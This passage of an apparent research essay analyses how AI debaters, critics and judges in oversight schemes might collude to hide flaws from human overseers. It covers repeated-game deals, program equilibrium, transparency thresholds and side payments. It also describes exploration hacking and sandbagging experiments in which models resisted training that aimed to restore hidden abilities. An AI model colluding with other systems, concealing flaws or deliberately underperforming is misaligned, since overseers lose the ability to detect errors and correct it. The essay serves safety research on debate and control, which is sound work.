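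This result doesn't imply that honest debate is the option both agents want to leave, or that they can reach the better one. The gain may also be tiny. In the earlier model of a proposer that pays a critic, a tiny joint gain was enough for a deal, but only because no value was lost in making the payment or enforcing the deal. Any such loss, including the expected loss from the overseer noticing, reduces the gain. Imperfect opposition therefore probably gives the agents a motive to make a deal, but how much that motive matters depends on how much they would lose in making and enforcing one.

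### Rivals with a common interest

Some participants in the 2022 exchange thought powerful AI systems would be natural enemies. One argued that if two systems each want to reshape the universe in their own way, only one can succeed in the end. Their game would be strictly zero-sum, and any alliance would last only until one was strong enough to break it. Another replied that the game has a third outcome, and Yudkowsky endorsed this reply.

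| Outcome | Value to system A | Value to system B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B takes control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither does, because people switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is lower in the last row, so this isn't a constant-sum game. Rescaling the values doesn't make it one, because multiplying A's values by a and B's by b gives totals of a, b and 0, which are equal only if a and b are both zero. Each system would choose a coin toss for control, worth 0.5, or even a 1% chance of control, over the certainty that people switch it off.

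In a constant-sum version, each system would have to dislike the other's victory as much as it liked its own. It might value its own victory at 1, its rival's at −1 and joint failure at 0. A coin toss for control would then be worth 0, the same as joint failure, so the systems would have no reason to help each other against people. These preferences would be unusual, because a system that only wants control would consider its rival's victory no worse than its own shutdown.

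The first participant answered that joint failure was very unlikely among systems much more capable than people, and that people were just another party that either system might ally with. This may be a fair description of a world where nobody can switch the systems off, but the overseer of a debate can retrain or shut down both debaters. If both have aims the overseer would reject, both gain when the overseer doesn't find out, however much those aims conflict.

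Yudkowsky also expected the AI systems to ally with each other and not with people, because he thought they could predict one another's reasoning well enough to make their cooperation conditional on it, while people couldn't predict the systems as well. He argued that if people could, they could strike a reliable bargain with one system and wouldn't need several to check one another. This last step seems unjustified, because an overseer can reward an agent for evidence that the overseer can check without predicting the agent's reasoning.

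Drexler thought dismissing a promising approach required something like a theorem. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect a formal proof, because there is surely some possible group of 20 superintelligences in which one would betray the rest. He accepted that developers might be able to keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but he doubted such systems could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. His claim is therefore about what training would probably produce at very high levels of capability, and debate could still work with weaker models even if he is right. He would still have preferred a single AI that worked on one engineering problem and never thought about minds, because AI systems that check one another for deception have to be good at thinking about deception.

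In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, David Dalrymple (davidad) takes a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. He accepts Drexler's arguments that designers can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this requires careful design and a large ensemble of systems. For a two-player game without further constraints, such as debate, he agrees with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems become superintelligent.

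Adding critics might make a flaw harder to hide. In a debate, only Bob has to keep quiet for a flaw in Alice's answer to stay hidden. If he does so 95% of the time, the overseer rarely hears about a flaw. If 20 critics each keep quiet 95% of the time and decide independently, all of them keep quiet only about 36% of the time. But the critics may not decide independently. If they are copies of one model and always make the same choice, they all keep quiet 95% of the time, however many there are.

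### The cookie game

A motive to cooperate isn't enough to make agents cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would like mutual silence, but both talk anyway. In *On heterogeneous objectives*, Paul Christiano (2015) uses a small example to show how many ways there may be around this obstacle. Each day, each of two agents has a chance to steal a cookie. A successful thief gets 1. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 and the other agent gets 1. In an oversight scheme, stealing a cookie would correspond to slipping a flaw past the overseer, and interfering to exposing the flaw.

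If both agents try to steal, their payoffs for the day are as follows, with Alice's first.

| | Bob interferes | Bob lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice interferes** | −1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| **Alice lets it pass** | −2, 2 | 1, 1 |

An agent that interferes and still gets its own cookie earns 2. Interfering adds 1 to an agent's payoff whatever the other does, so each agent should expect the other to interfere and should not try to steal. No cookies disappear, so the overseer might conclude that the scheme works, but both agents get 0. They would each get 1 a day if they let each other steal, and Christiano describes several ways they could arrange this.

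Each agent might commit in advance to stopping the other if and only if the other stops it. If both can make this commitment credible, both steal and neither interferes. Christiano thinks that each agent has a strong incentive to commit and will therefore look for any possible way to do so. The two policies refer to each other, which creates a puzzle, because both are satisfied if neither agent interferes but also if both do.

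If commitments are impossible, repetition may do the same work. Suppose each agent lets the other steal as long as the other has always done so, and goes back to guarding the cookies for good after any interference. An agent that keeps to the deal gets 1 every day. One that breaks it gets 2 that day, from its own cookie and from stopping the other, and nothing afterwards. How these compare depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a reward of 1 tomorrow. Keeping the deal is worth

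1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

This is at least 2 when δ is at least one half, so the deal holds unless an agent values tomorrow's reward at less than half of today's. If the agents don't discount the future but may never meet again, δ is the probability that they will meet the next day. The threat to go back to guarding cookies is credible because each agent would guard anyway if it expected the other to guard.

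An overseer could make this deal harder to keep. If the reward for interfering were r instead of 1, an agent that broke the deal would get 1 + r, and the deal would hold only if δ were at least r/(1 + r). With r = 9, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Larger rewards didn't prevent the side payment discussed earlier, because the proposer could offer more. They help here because the agents can compensate each other only with future cookies, which are worth 1 a day. A known last day would also help. Both agents would interfere on that day because they would have no future cookies to lose. Knowing this, they would also interfere the day before, and so on back to the first day. Even when the deal can hold, the agents may not reach it, because guarding the cookies every day is also an equilibrium. For example, courts mostly work even though opposing lawyers meet each other more often than they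 meet any one client.

The overseer could let the agents meet only once, but Christiano considers how they might still collude if they can see each other's reasoning. One agent could commit to not interfering by deliberately changing its own policy or adopting a false belief, such as that interfering isn't worthwhile. The other could then see that it was safe to steal. Agents that can't see each other's thoughts might get the same result by talking, provided that lying takes at least a little extra mental work. They wouldn't need an official channel, since they could communicate through any way of observing each other. All this requires agents that can deliberately distort their own beliefs or policies, which Christiano thinks many kinds of minds can't do.

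Agents that can't communicate may still predict each other. Suppose Alice and Bob reason so similarly that, when both steal, Bob's choice to interfere or not matches hers with probability p. If she lets his theft pass, she expects p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2), or 3p − 2. If p is above two thirds, this is more than the 0 she would get if nobody stole. An agent that takes Bob's choice as given would reject this reasoning, because interfering adds 1 to its payoff whatever Bob does. According to Christiano, much depends on whether training selects agents for policies that lead to high rewards or for individual decisions that do. Only the first kind of agent may let the theft pass. He adds a stranger case in which one agent can simulate the other. This presumably matters because an agent that might be inside a simulation has a reason to behave as it wants the real one to.

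*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives a more general argument for mutual prediction. Poor reasoners go wrong in many different ways, but there is a best action for any given situation and goal, so reasoners should become more alike as they improve. This makes it plausible that superintelligent agents could predict each other well. But predicting each other well doesn't guarantee a deal, since two excellent reasoners that each take the other's choice as given would correctly predict that both will interfere.

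Christiano's best case for worrying about collusion is that blocking one route after another leaves the underlying problem in place, because the agents still have an outcome they both prefer and need only a single gap to reach it. If so, a designer who trains two parts of a system for different objectives should expect the whole system to pursue some compromise between them. Christiano wasn't convinced by this argument, because he doubted that ordinary training would produce agents that sacrifice reward on their own task to influence one another.

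### Enforcing a deal without a court

Colluding agents can't enforce a deal in court, so they need some other assurance that it will hold. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the arrangement that Yudkowsky has in mind. The agents read each other's code, negotiate terms that give each at least what it could expect from a conflict, and adopt a shared utility function that reflects the agreement. For example, if a fight would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, two equally strong agents could each expect 40% from fighting but get 50% by agreeing to share. Once they have the same utility function, neither has a reason to break the agreement. The post also gives two reasons to doubt that it would work quite like this. An explicit utility function may not capture everything an agent values, and the code an agent shows may not be the code it runs.

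Game theorists have a more precise version of the idea. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program to act on its behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses a move. In the modern definition, given by Duclaux and colleagues, two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Access to the source code makes conditional promises possible, since a program can do one thing if the code shows that the other will cooperate and something else if it doesn't.

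Suppose the programs play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player that defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets −1. In a debate, cooperating would mean keeping quiet about the other's flaw. Tennenholtz's simplest solution, now called CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If Bob replaces his CliqueBot with any other program, Alice's CliqueBot defects, and he gets at most 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

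CliqueBot is fragile because it would defect against a program that behaves identically but has one different variable name. Andrew Critch and colleagues avoid this with a program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". DupocBot searches every mathematical proof up to a certain length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it.

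When DupocBot plays a copy of itself, both copies cooperate, as long as they search through long enough proofs. This may be surprising, because each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. That could seem to lead to an endless regress in which neither finds a proof and both defect. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if a system of mathematics can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself.

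"DupocBot cooperates with its copy" is such a statement. If the statement has a short enough proof, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes the statement true. Anyone can see this from the code without running it. Leaving aside the limit on proof length, the usual proof of Löb's theorem then goes as follows.

1. Construct a sentence, X, that means "if X has a proof, then DupocBot cooperates with its copy". Logicians have a standard method for writing sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
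2. Suppose X has a proof. Then the statement "X has a proof" has one too, since one can exhibit the proof of X and check it. Together with X, this gives a proof that DupocBot cooperates.
3. DupocBot would find that proof and cooperate. So if X has a proof, DupocBot cooperates.
4. Step 3 has established exactly what X means, so it is a proof of X. By step 2, there is also a proof that DupocBot cooperates. Both copies find it, and both cooperate.

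No step assumes that either copy has already decided to cooperate. The copies reason about what their code implies instead of simulating each other, which could go on forever.

Small changes to the code can reverse the result. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, which makes it look more generous than DupocBot. Yet two CupodBots defect against each other, because in their case a proof of defection would make defection true. When DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The outcome of this match was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it in November 2026. They observed that swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so the two must make opposite moves. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a program that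 defects, it must be the one that defects.

In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), rejects the idea that superintelligent systems could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He argues that each player wants to persuade the other to cooperate and then defect, so both defect even though neither likes the result. This reasoning fails against DupocBot, which a defecting player can't persuade to cooperate. But Hotz sees the disagreement as being about whether AI systems will resemble formal systems or "inscrutable weight matrices", and he expects the matrices. Program equilibrium supports Yudkowsky, but much less so if agents don't have code that other agents can prove things about.

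Even readable code provides only a means of enforcement. In a strictly constant-sum debate, there would still be no deal worth enforcing.

### How much the agents must know about each other

Real AI agents usually know something about one another without being able to read each other's code. An agent may know that its opponent comes from the same company or model family, or may be able to send it test questions. To study such cases, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a set of probabilities for which program it is facing. These can range from identifying the opponent exactly, as in Tennenholtz's games, to giving no information about it. With no information, choosing a program is equivalent to choosing whether to cooperate.

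Between the extremes, the outcome depends on whether an agent could break the deal undetected. Suppose a player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this, the possible outcomes when each submits a single program are just the ordinary Nash equilibria, so in a prisoner's dilemma both defect. For example, Alice might test Bob's program on sample questions before dealing with it. If the program can tell when it is being tested, it can cooperate then and defect in the real interaction. Doubt about whether an agent runs the code it shows to others is a version of the same problem.

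This result is encouraging for an overseer, who may need to hide only the information about each agent that would reveal whether it will keep its side of a deal. But the theorem assumes that the two players choose their programs separately. If a developer uses copies of one model for both debaters, a change in training changes both, and neither copy can replace itself with another program unnoticed. Such debaters may therefore be unusually well informed about each other.

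The experiments tested eight short programs in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given above. Four of the programs were DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The other four first simulate how the opponent would treat one of the simpler programs. Duclaux and colleagues worked out how each pair would play and then calculated the equilibria. They also simulated populations in which programs meet at random and become more common when they earn more than average.

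When the programs had full knowledge of their opponents, the equilibria fell into three groups. Mutual cooperation occurred with certainty in one group, with probability 11/18 in another, and never in the third. All 1,000 simulated populations, each with a random starting mix, ended in full cooperation with DupocBot present. DupocBot can start to spread in a population of programs that always defect because it gets 0 against them, the same as they get against each other, but 2 against a copy of itself.

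The result held up fairly well when the set of programs changed. Adding two programs that each cooperate with everyone except one opponent (DupocBot, in one case) reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. The outcomes of some pairings also depend on an unsolved question in logic about how long it takes to prove that a search for a proof has failed. Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer in their main results, and under the other, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

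They then varied how much the programs knew about their opponents. They measured transparency as the average share of the initial uncertainty about an opponent's identity that a program's information removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so a transparency of 0.5 leaves uncertainty worth one and a half answers. A program cooperated if the probability that its opponent was one it was willing to cooperate with was above a certain level, called its caution. In one version of the experiment, programs tended to mistake an opponent for others that behave similarly, and in the other, for programs with similar code.

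At each level of caution, full cooperation became possible once transparency reached a sharp threshold. With a caution of 0.8 and confusion between similar behaviours, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

| Caution | Threshold when programs confuse similar behaviour | Threshold when programs confuse similar code |
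|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation, and none below it did. Most of those below it settled on mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where populations kept changing and cooperated about a fifth of the time. More transparency therefore allowed more cooperation and made it more likely to emerge. If cooperation means two agents hiding each other's flaws, an overseer would want to keep the agents below the threshold.

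The thresholds are not a guide for doing so. Duclaux and colleagues gave every program in a run the same level of caution, so they didn't test how much caution agents would choose for themselves. The thresholds also don't prove that more information always helps cooperation. Under the other answer to the logical question, full cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but when caution was high, it was also possible in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between. An overseer who reduced what the agents knew might then move them from a range without cooperation into one where it is possible.

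The experiments also provide little evidence about trained language models, because none took part as a player. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of computer-checked proofs, but the players were short programs that follow fixed rules. Even for these programs, a full search for proofs would take too much computation, so Duclaux and colleagues proved how they would behave instead of running them. A language model has billions of numerical weights, and nobody knows how to prove in advance whether it will keep a promise. Duclaux and colleagues haven't tested this, but they expect the effect of transparency to appear in the most capable language models too, and suggest that tools for interpreting a model's internal computation might let other agents predict its behaviour.

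The set of programs also included conditional cooperators from the start, so the simulations show that such programs spread once they exist and can recognise each other, but not whether training a debater to win would ever produce one. Trained agents may also cooperate for reasons unrelated to proofs or code. Agents helped one another in the OpenAI incident of July 2026, but nobody had varied what they knew about each other, so the incident can't show whether that knowledge led them to help.

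## The view that system design and training can prevent deals

Agents with a common interest still have to arrange a deal and keep to it. Eric Drexler and Paul Christiano both think developers can prevent such deals. Drexler would choose and separate the agents so that a deal is hard to reach and easy to spoil. Christiano doubts that ordinary training produces agents that give up their own reward to help a partner. Drexler's argument gives little reassurance about standard debate, which has only two agents, usually copies of one model. Christiano's argument applies better to debate, but it assumes that the critic sometimes tries the arguments that would expose its partner, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

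### Drexler's conditions

Drexler made his case in a 2019 report and later adapted it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He would divide a large task among many systems instead of building one superintelligent agent. Some would compete to propose plans and others to find problems with them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and other systems would monitor the work. No single system would have to be trustworthy, as long as the systems didn't collude.

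He lists six conditions that make collusion easier, each with an opposite that makes it harder. The last column of the table applies them to a debate between two copies of one model.

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Standard debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | There are few | There are many | Two |
| Defectors | The others can succeed without them | One is enough to spoil the plan | One is enough, but only the opponent can defect |
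| Similarity | Agents share a history and goals | Histories differ and goals conflict | Same history, opposed rewards |
| Communication | Any two agents can talk freely | Information flows through few channels | One channel, which the judge also reads |
| Repetition | Agents meet often and see each other's moves | Each makes a single move and sees little | Several turns, and many debates during training |
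| Shared knowledge | Everyone knows all of this | Agents lack this knowledge | Both know the rules and may guess that they are copies |

Debate clearly does badly on three conditions that make collusion harder, because it uses few debaters, and they are similar and share knowledge. The similarity is deliberate. Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters through self-play, in which a model competes against itself, and Beth Barnes told the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate would probably use two copies of the same model. The debaters' opposed rewards help discourage collusion, but they don't make the copies reason differently.

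Whether a system prevents communication and repetition depends on the details of its design and training. The judge can read everything the debaters tell each other, but Holland, Zhu and Xue showed that a debater can hide extra information in its arguments. After training, a fixed model with no memory of earlier debates treats each one as new, and Drexler recommends this setup. But during training, each debate can change the model and so affect later debates.

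Drexler thinks developers would often choose the safer conditions anyway. Several different systems are likely to give better answers than one, different critics notice different mistakes, and each system needs only the information relevant to its own task. These are sensible reasons to use a larger and more varied group of agents, but they don't apply to a debate in its usual form.

### When one defector is enough

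The earlier model, in which a proposer pays a critic for its silence, can show why the number of critics might matter. Exposing a flaw moves a reward of g from the proposer to the critic, while silence gives the proposer an outside stake of a and gives the critic an outside stake of b. With a single critic, a deal is possible whenever a + b > 0, however large g is.

Now suppose that n critics have noticed the flaw, and that any critic that breaks the silence alone collects the whole reward g. Each critic needs a payment of at least g − b to stay silent, so the proposer must pay n(g − b) in total. It will pay at most g + a to avoid exposure. A deal is therefore possible only if

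n(g − b) < g + a.

With g = 1, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, paying off one critic costs 0.9, which the proposer will pay. Paying off two costs 1.8, but the proposer will pay at most 1.2, so there is no deal. With more than one critic, a larger reward for exposing flaws helps the overseer, because it raises the price of every critic but raises the proposer's limit only once.

This advantage disappears if the critics can make a binding agreement. Without a deal, all of them would expose the flaw and share the reward, so each would expect g/n. If no critic can back out, each needs only slightly more than g/n − b, and the total price falls to g − nb. A deal is then possible whenever a + nb > 0. In the example, two critics would cost 0.8 in total, less than a single critic. Adding critics therefore protects the overseer if each remains free to defect, but it can make a deal cheaper if they can bind themselves.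 Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable agents to find a way to do so.

### Objections to relying on separation

The example shows that larger groups aren't always harder to organise. Participants in the 2022 exchange between Drexler and Yudkowsky raised other difficulties. Copies of one model might have no reason to defect against each other. Developers would struggle to restrict communication between models that work over the internet, or to give language models different knowledge, because they all learn from much the same text. A single large model may also do better than a group of smaller, more varied ones, so the safer design might perform worse.

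Keeping agents apart might not be enough either. Yudkowsky thinks capable agents could predict one another well enough to cooperate without exchanging messages. Another participant answered that an agent shown only one question can't tell whether it is still in training, where a deceptive answer would be penalised. But this helps only if the agent really can't tell and if training can recognise the deception.

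Drexler replied that his critics were answering a claim he hadn't made. They held that collusion would defeat every arrangement of this kind, and he needed only one that worked. Examples of designs that fail don't refute him, because developers can avoid those designs. One critic found this standard unhelpful, because developers need to know how likely an approach is to succeed when deciding where to put their effort. Drexler's reply answers the claim that collusion is inevitable, but his list contains conditions that tend to hinder collusion, and he hasn't demonstrated a complete system in which very capable agents fail to collude.

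He also accepted that copies need special care. An overseer should treat any number of copies as a single source of information, so their agreement would count as only one opinion. It could deny them new shared information, or a shared clock they could use to coordinate their timing. It could also save a copy's state and rerun it many times under different circumstances to see when its behaviour changes. An overseer could add these precautions to a debate, but treating both debaters as one source would undermine the usual reason for having a second debater. The overseer would then have to rely on training to make the copies oppose each other.

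### What gradient descent selects for

Christiano's argument is about stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. In *On heterogeneous objectives*, which also contains the cookie game, he describes the method roughly as follows.

1. The model receives an input, B, which may depend on what the model did earlier.
2. The method works out how small changes to the model would alter its loss on this input. The loss is a penalty that training tries to reduce.
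3. It makes a small change that reduces the loss, then moves to the next input.

The method holds the input fixed while it compares changes. For a critic in a debate, the input includes the opponent's earlier answer, so training compares different responses to that answer but doesn't credit a response for making the opponent more helpful in a later debate. An agent that steals cookies under a long-term agreement needs that credit, because it gives up reward now to keep its partner's cooperation.

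Christiano supports this with a regret bound, which limits how much worse a learner does than the best fixed alternative. The bound applies when the loss is convex, which means that small downhill steps can't leave the learner stuck in a poor solution. Let fᵢ be the model in round i, Bᵢ its input, ℓ the loss, and f′ any fixed alternative model. Over T rounds,

Σ ℓ(fᵢ(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) ≤ Σ ℓ(f′(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) + R(T), where R(T)/T approaches zero.

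The left side is the learner's total loss. The sum on the right is the loss the alternative would have had on the same inputs. The learner may do worse by up to R(T), but R(T) grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average difference per round approaches zero.

In the simplified debate, where a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a coin toss 0.5, exposing the opponent's flaw earns a critic 0.5 more than silence, whatever the opponent does. If the critic has stayed silent in S of T debates, it would have earned 0.5S more by always exposing flaws. The bound limits this difference to R(T), so S is at most 2R(T). If R(T) is √T, for example, the critic has stayed silent in at most 200 of 10,000 debates, or 2%. After a million debates, the limit is 2,000, or 0.2%.

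An outside stake doesn't change this calculation, because the training reward doesn't include it. A promise of future favours doesn't change it either, because in the comparison, the alternative policy still receives every favour the opponent actually did, even if a real opponent would have stopped helping a critic that exposed its flaws. A low-regret critic therefore breaks agreements that a more far-sighted agent would keep, even when breaking them leaves it worse off in the long run.

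A debater can choose any statement it can write, so it has far more than two options. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) study repeated debates with N possible statements and use an existing algorithm whose regret grows in proportion to √(T ln N) over T debates. Because of the logarithm, regret stays manageable even when the number of statements is huge. With 2^1000 statements and a million debates, average regret would be about 0.03 per debate on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring a constant factor. But the algorithm needs an oracle, which a trained language model can only approximate. The oracle is an idealised procedure that finds the best response to the opponent's whole history after adding random noise to the rewards.

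If both players have low regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by committing in advance to a single move. In the simplified debate, the only such equilibrium is for both debaters to expose each other. But if the rules reward both debaters whenever the judge approves of both answers, even a critic with no regret may stay silent. Christiano's argument therefore still needs opposed rewards. The protocol by Li and colleagues suits the argument well because honest play is a dominant strategy there, so it does at least as well as any fixed alternative.

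### Christiano's exceptions

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to the models that developers train. Christiano set this aside as a general difficulty of training, not specific to collusion. But he thought that training a very flexible model for a very long time might produce parts that behave like genes, altering the loss around them in ways that help them survive. If that happened, a model could resist changes that would improve its score.

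Other learning rules may also behave differently. In temporal-difference learning, a system estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and corrects its earlier estimates using later ones. Christiano saw no obvious reason this would encourage collusion, but thought the question deserved study. The period over which training counts rewards probably matters more than the learning rule. If training credits a critic with its total reward over many debates with the same partner, keeping an agreement can raise that total, and the critic may learn to keep it.

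Christiano's most serious exception is that training itself might create sophisticated agents with long-term goals, because becoming one might be the easiest way to do well at many tasks. He imagined an AI that loves hamburgers and does its work because the developers give it hamburgers in return. Such an agent could behave well in training to get hamburgers, and might later collude if that got it more. In 2015 he saw little reason to expect this, and he thought that if it did happen, developers would face the wider problem of not controlling their systems' goals. He agreed that developers shouldn't rely on conflict between agents with long-term goals, because such agents would probably find a compromise.

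Some of his suggestions resemble Drexler's. Developers could divide decisions into small pieces and have each agent care only about its next reward. A collusive plan would then need the cooperation of many short-sighted agents, none of which could commit the others to it. Developers could also avoid training agents to treat a copy's decision as linked to their own. If developers could predict, with help from other AI systems, where agents would collude, they could train agents not to collude in those situations.

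### The exchange over myopic training

Myopic training rewards an action only for its immediate results. The idea that it might help prevent collusion came up in a discussion of the post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. The post proposed a debate in which the debaters' rewards don't add up to a constant. A debater gets 1 for a convincing objection to its opponent's last statement, and the opponent loses 2. Either debater can concede at any time.

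The larger penalty is meant to discourage false objections. Suppose a debate ends after each turn with probability p, and an honest opponent will refute any false objection if it gets the chance. If the penalty were 1, a false objection would earn 1 − (1 − p), or p, on average, so the debater would always gain by making one. With a penalty of 2, it earns 1 − 2(1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is negative if p is less than one half, so conceding is better than lying. However, each successful objection lowers the debaters' combined reward by 1, so they would earn more in total if neither objected to anything.

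One of the researchers then developing the rules of debate raised the standard worry that such rewards might encourage collusion. The post's author replied that this worry "over-anthropomorphizes the training process". In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more in the current round, so an agent trained myopically learns to defect. The author conceded that developers would have to use only training methods that work this way. Training might also produce an agent that has its own goals and colludes, and developers would need other methods to prevent that.

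It is unclear how myopic the training should be. The penalty for a false objection comes only after the opponent's next statement. If training counts only the debater's own turn, every convincing objection scores 1, so the debater learns to object whether or not its objections are valid. If training also counts the opponent's reply, false objections are penalized again, but the debater can now gain by discouraging the opponent from replying. A very short horizon may therefore keep the debater from staying silent without making it honest. After a discussion with another researcher, the author conceded that the post gave little reason to prefer this scoring to a constant-sum game.

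### Why the critic has to explore

Christiano describes gradient descent as capable of calculating what a slightly different response would have scored. In a debate, however, training can reinforce only the arguments that the debaters actually try.

Suppose training samples eight critiques of each of 100,000 flawed answers and reinforces the better ones. A critic that mentions the flaw 1% of the time will mention it at least once in about 8% of these groups of eight, so training has many successes to reinforce. A critic that mentions it once in a million attempts has about a 45% chance of never mentioning it in the whole run. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploration Hacking* that a widely used training method of this kind learns nothing from the rewards when every response in a group scores the same.

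The 2025 safety case by Buhl and colleagues requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't losing much reward by avoiding certain strategies. A critic that deliberately hides a flaw could earn more reward by pointing it out, so evidence that further exploration would gain the critic little is also evidence that it isn't colluding.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much a flaw is worth to the critic. Suppose developers could show that no other policy would raise the critic's average reward by more than ε. If the critic hides flaws in a share s of debates, and exposing each would earn it an extra Δ, then sΔ can't exceed ε. So

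s ≤ ε/Δ.

With ε = 0.01 and Δ = 0.5, the critic hides flaws in at most 2% of debates. The guarantee is weaker for flaws that a judge would find harder to understand. In Kovařík's example of a hard-to-explain flaw, naming it raised the debater's expected reward by only 0.045 when confusion led to a draw. With Δ = 0.045, the critic could hide such flaws in up to 22% of debates.

Buhl and colleagues like this approach partly because it doesn't require a definition of scheming or a way to read a model's intentions. Developers need only compare the reward a model gets with the reward it could get. Besides training one debater further against a fixed opponent, they suggest training another model to predict the benefits of exploration, and taking many samples from a trusted model and using the best to estimate the available reward. Tools that examine a network's internal workings might help show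 whether training stopped because the model is playing well or because it avoided better strategies.

The safety case describes the lack of a reliable guarantee as a major gap. In a later discussion, one of its authors agreed that collusion between debaters was a concern and said the exploration guarantees were meant to address it. The author added that nobody knew whether any of the proposed methods would work.

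### If the judge joins in

An exploration guarantee is useful only if the judge rewards a critic for exposing flaws. In the plan by Buhl and colleagues, a model that simulates human judgement decides the debates. They acknowledge that this model might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. More exploration wouldn't help then, because the critic would get no reward when it tried honest criticism.

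The same author accepted that the safety case did little to address this kind of collusion. The author hoped the judge could be much less capable than the debaters, and perhaps not capable enough to manipulate its own training. Exploration guarantees might in principle apply to the judge too, but the developers would need a trustworthy source of human judgements to train it against.

A judge might do serious damage with relatively few false verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn the judge's standards from its verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers. In ordinary online learning, where learners do see an answer after each question, k false answers need not add many more than k mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some problems in learning through debate, k false verdicts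 can force a learner that would otherwise make only d mistakes to make a number proportional to d × k. With d = 20, 100 false verdicts could lead to thousands of mistakes. This is a worst case, and the result applies to verdicts that are wrong for any reason, but a colluding judge could presumably choose the most damaging ones.

Lechner and colleagues also describe problems that debaters with opposed goals can't learn to solve, although debaters that cooperate to find the truth make only a fixed number of mistakes on them. Training that prevents collusion may therefore still fail to produce correct answers. But the cooperative debaters in these proofs want to make as few mistakes as possible, and developers can't assume this of agents that might collude.

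### What training experiments have shown

When Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case, exploration hacking was mostly a hypothesis. Jang and colleagues have since shown that a model can do it if researchers train it to. They trained models to underperform deliberately on selected tasks in biosecurity and AI research, then tried to restore the hidden abilities with reinforcement learning (training by reward). Some models resisted this while still performing well on related tasks.

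In the experiments, monitors that read the models' reasoning or watched their actions could detect the behaviour, as could a test that added random noise to the models' weights. Training on examples of good work quickly restored the hidden abilities. Resistance was harder to produce on tasks with several test cases than on tasks with one, presumably because training could reinforce partial success. A judge that awards partial credit might help in the same way.

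Leading models that hadn't received this special training sometimes reasoned about suppressing their own exploration when they knew enough about how they were being trained. They did so more often when they got this information from their environment than from the developers' instructions. Jang and colleagues concluded that these models were held back mainly by unwillingness to act on such plans, rather than inability to form them. The paper mentions debate as a technique that exploration hacking could undermine, but its experiments didn't involve debaters.

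Using several different models might make hidden strategies easier to find. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* considers a case where one model avoids a successful action but another tries it. Developers could then train the first model on the second model's success. If this also made the first model more likely to try other actions it had been avoiding, a few good examples might end its resistance. Drexler's variety of agents would then be useful even if the agents never interacted, because one critic's arguments could be used to train another.

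The most direct evidence about debate comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained one model to play both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. To train Bob, the team sampled several critiques of the same solution and compared them, so Alice's answer stayed fixed, much as in Christiano's argument.

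One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. Bob often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did under either version, because the reward had overridden the difference in instructions.

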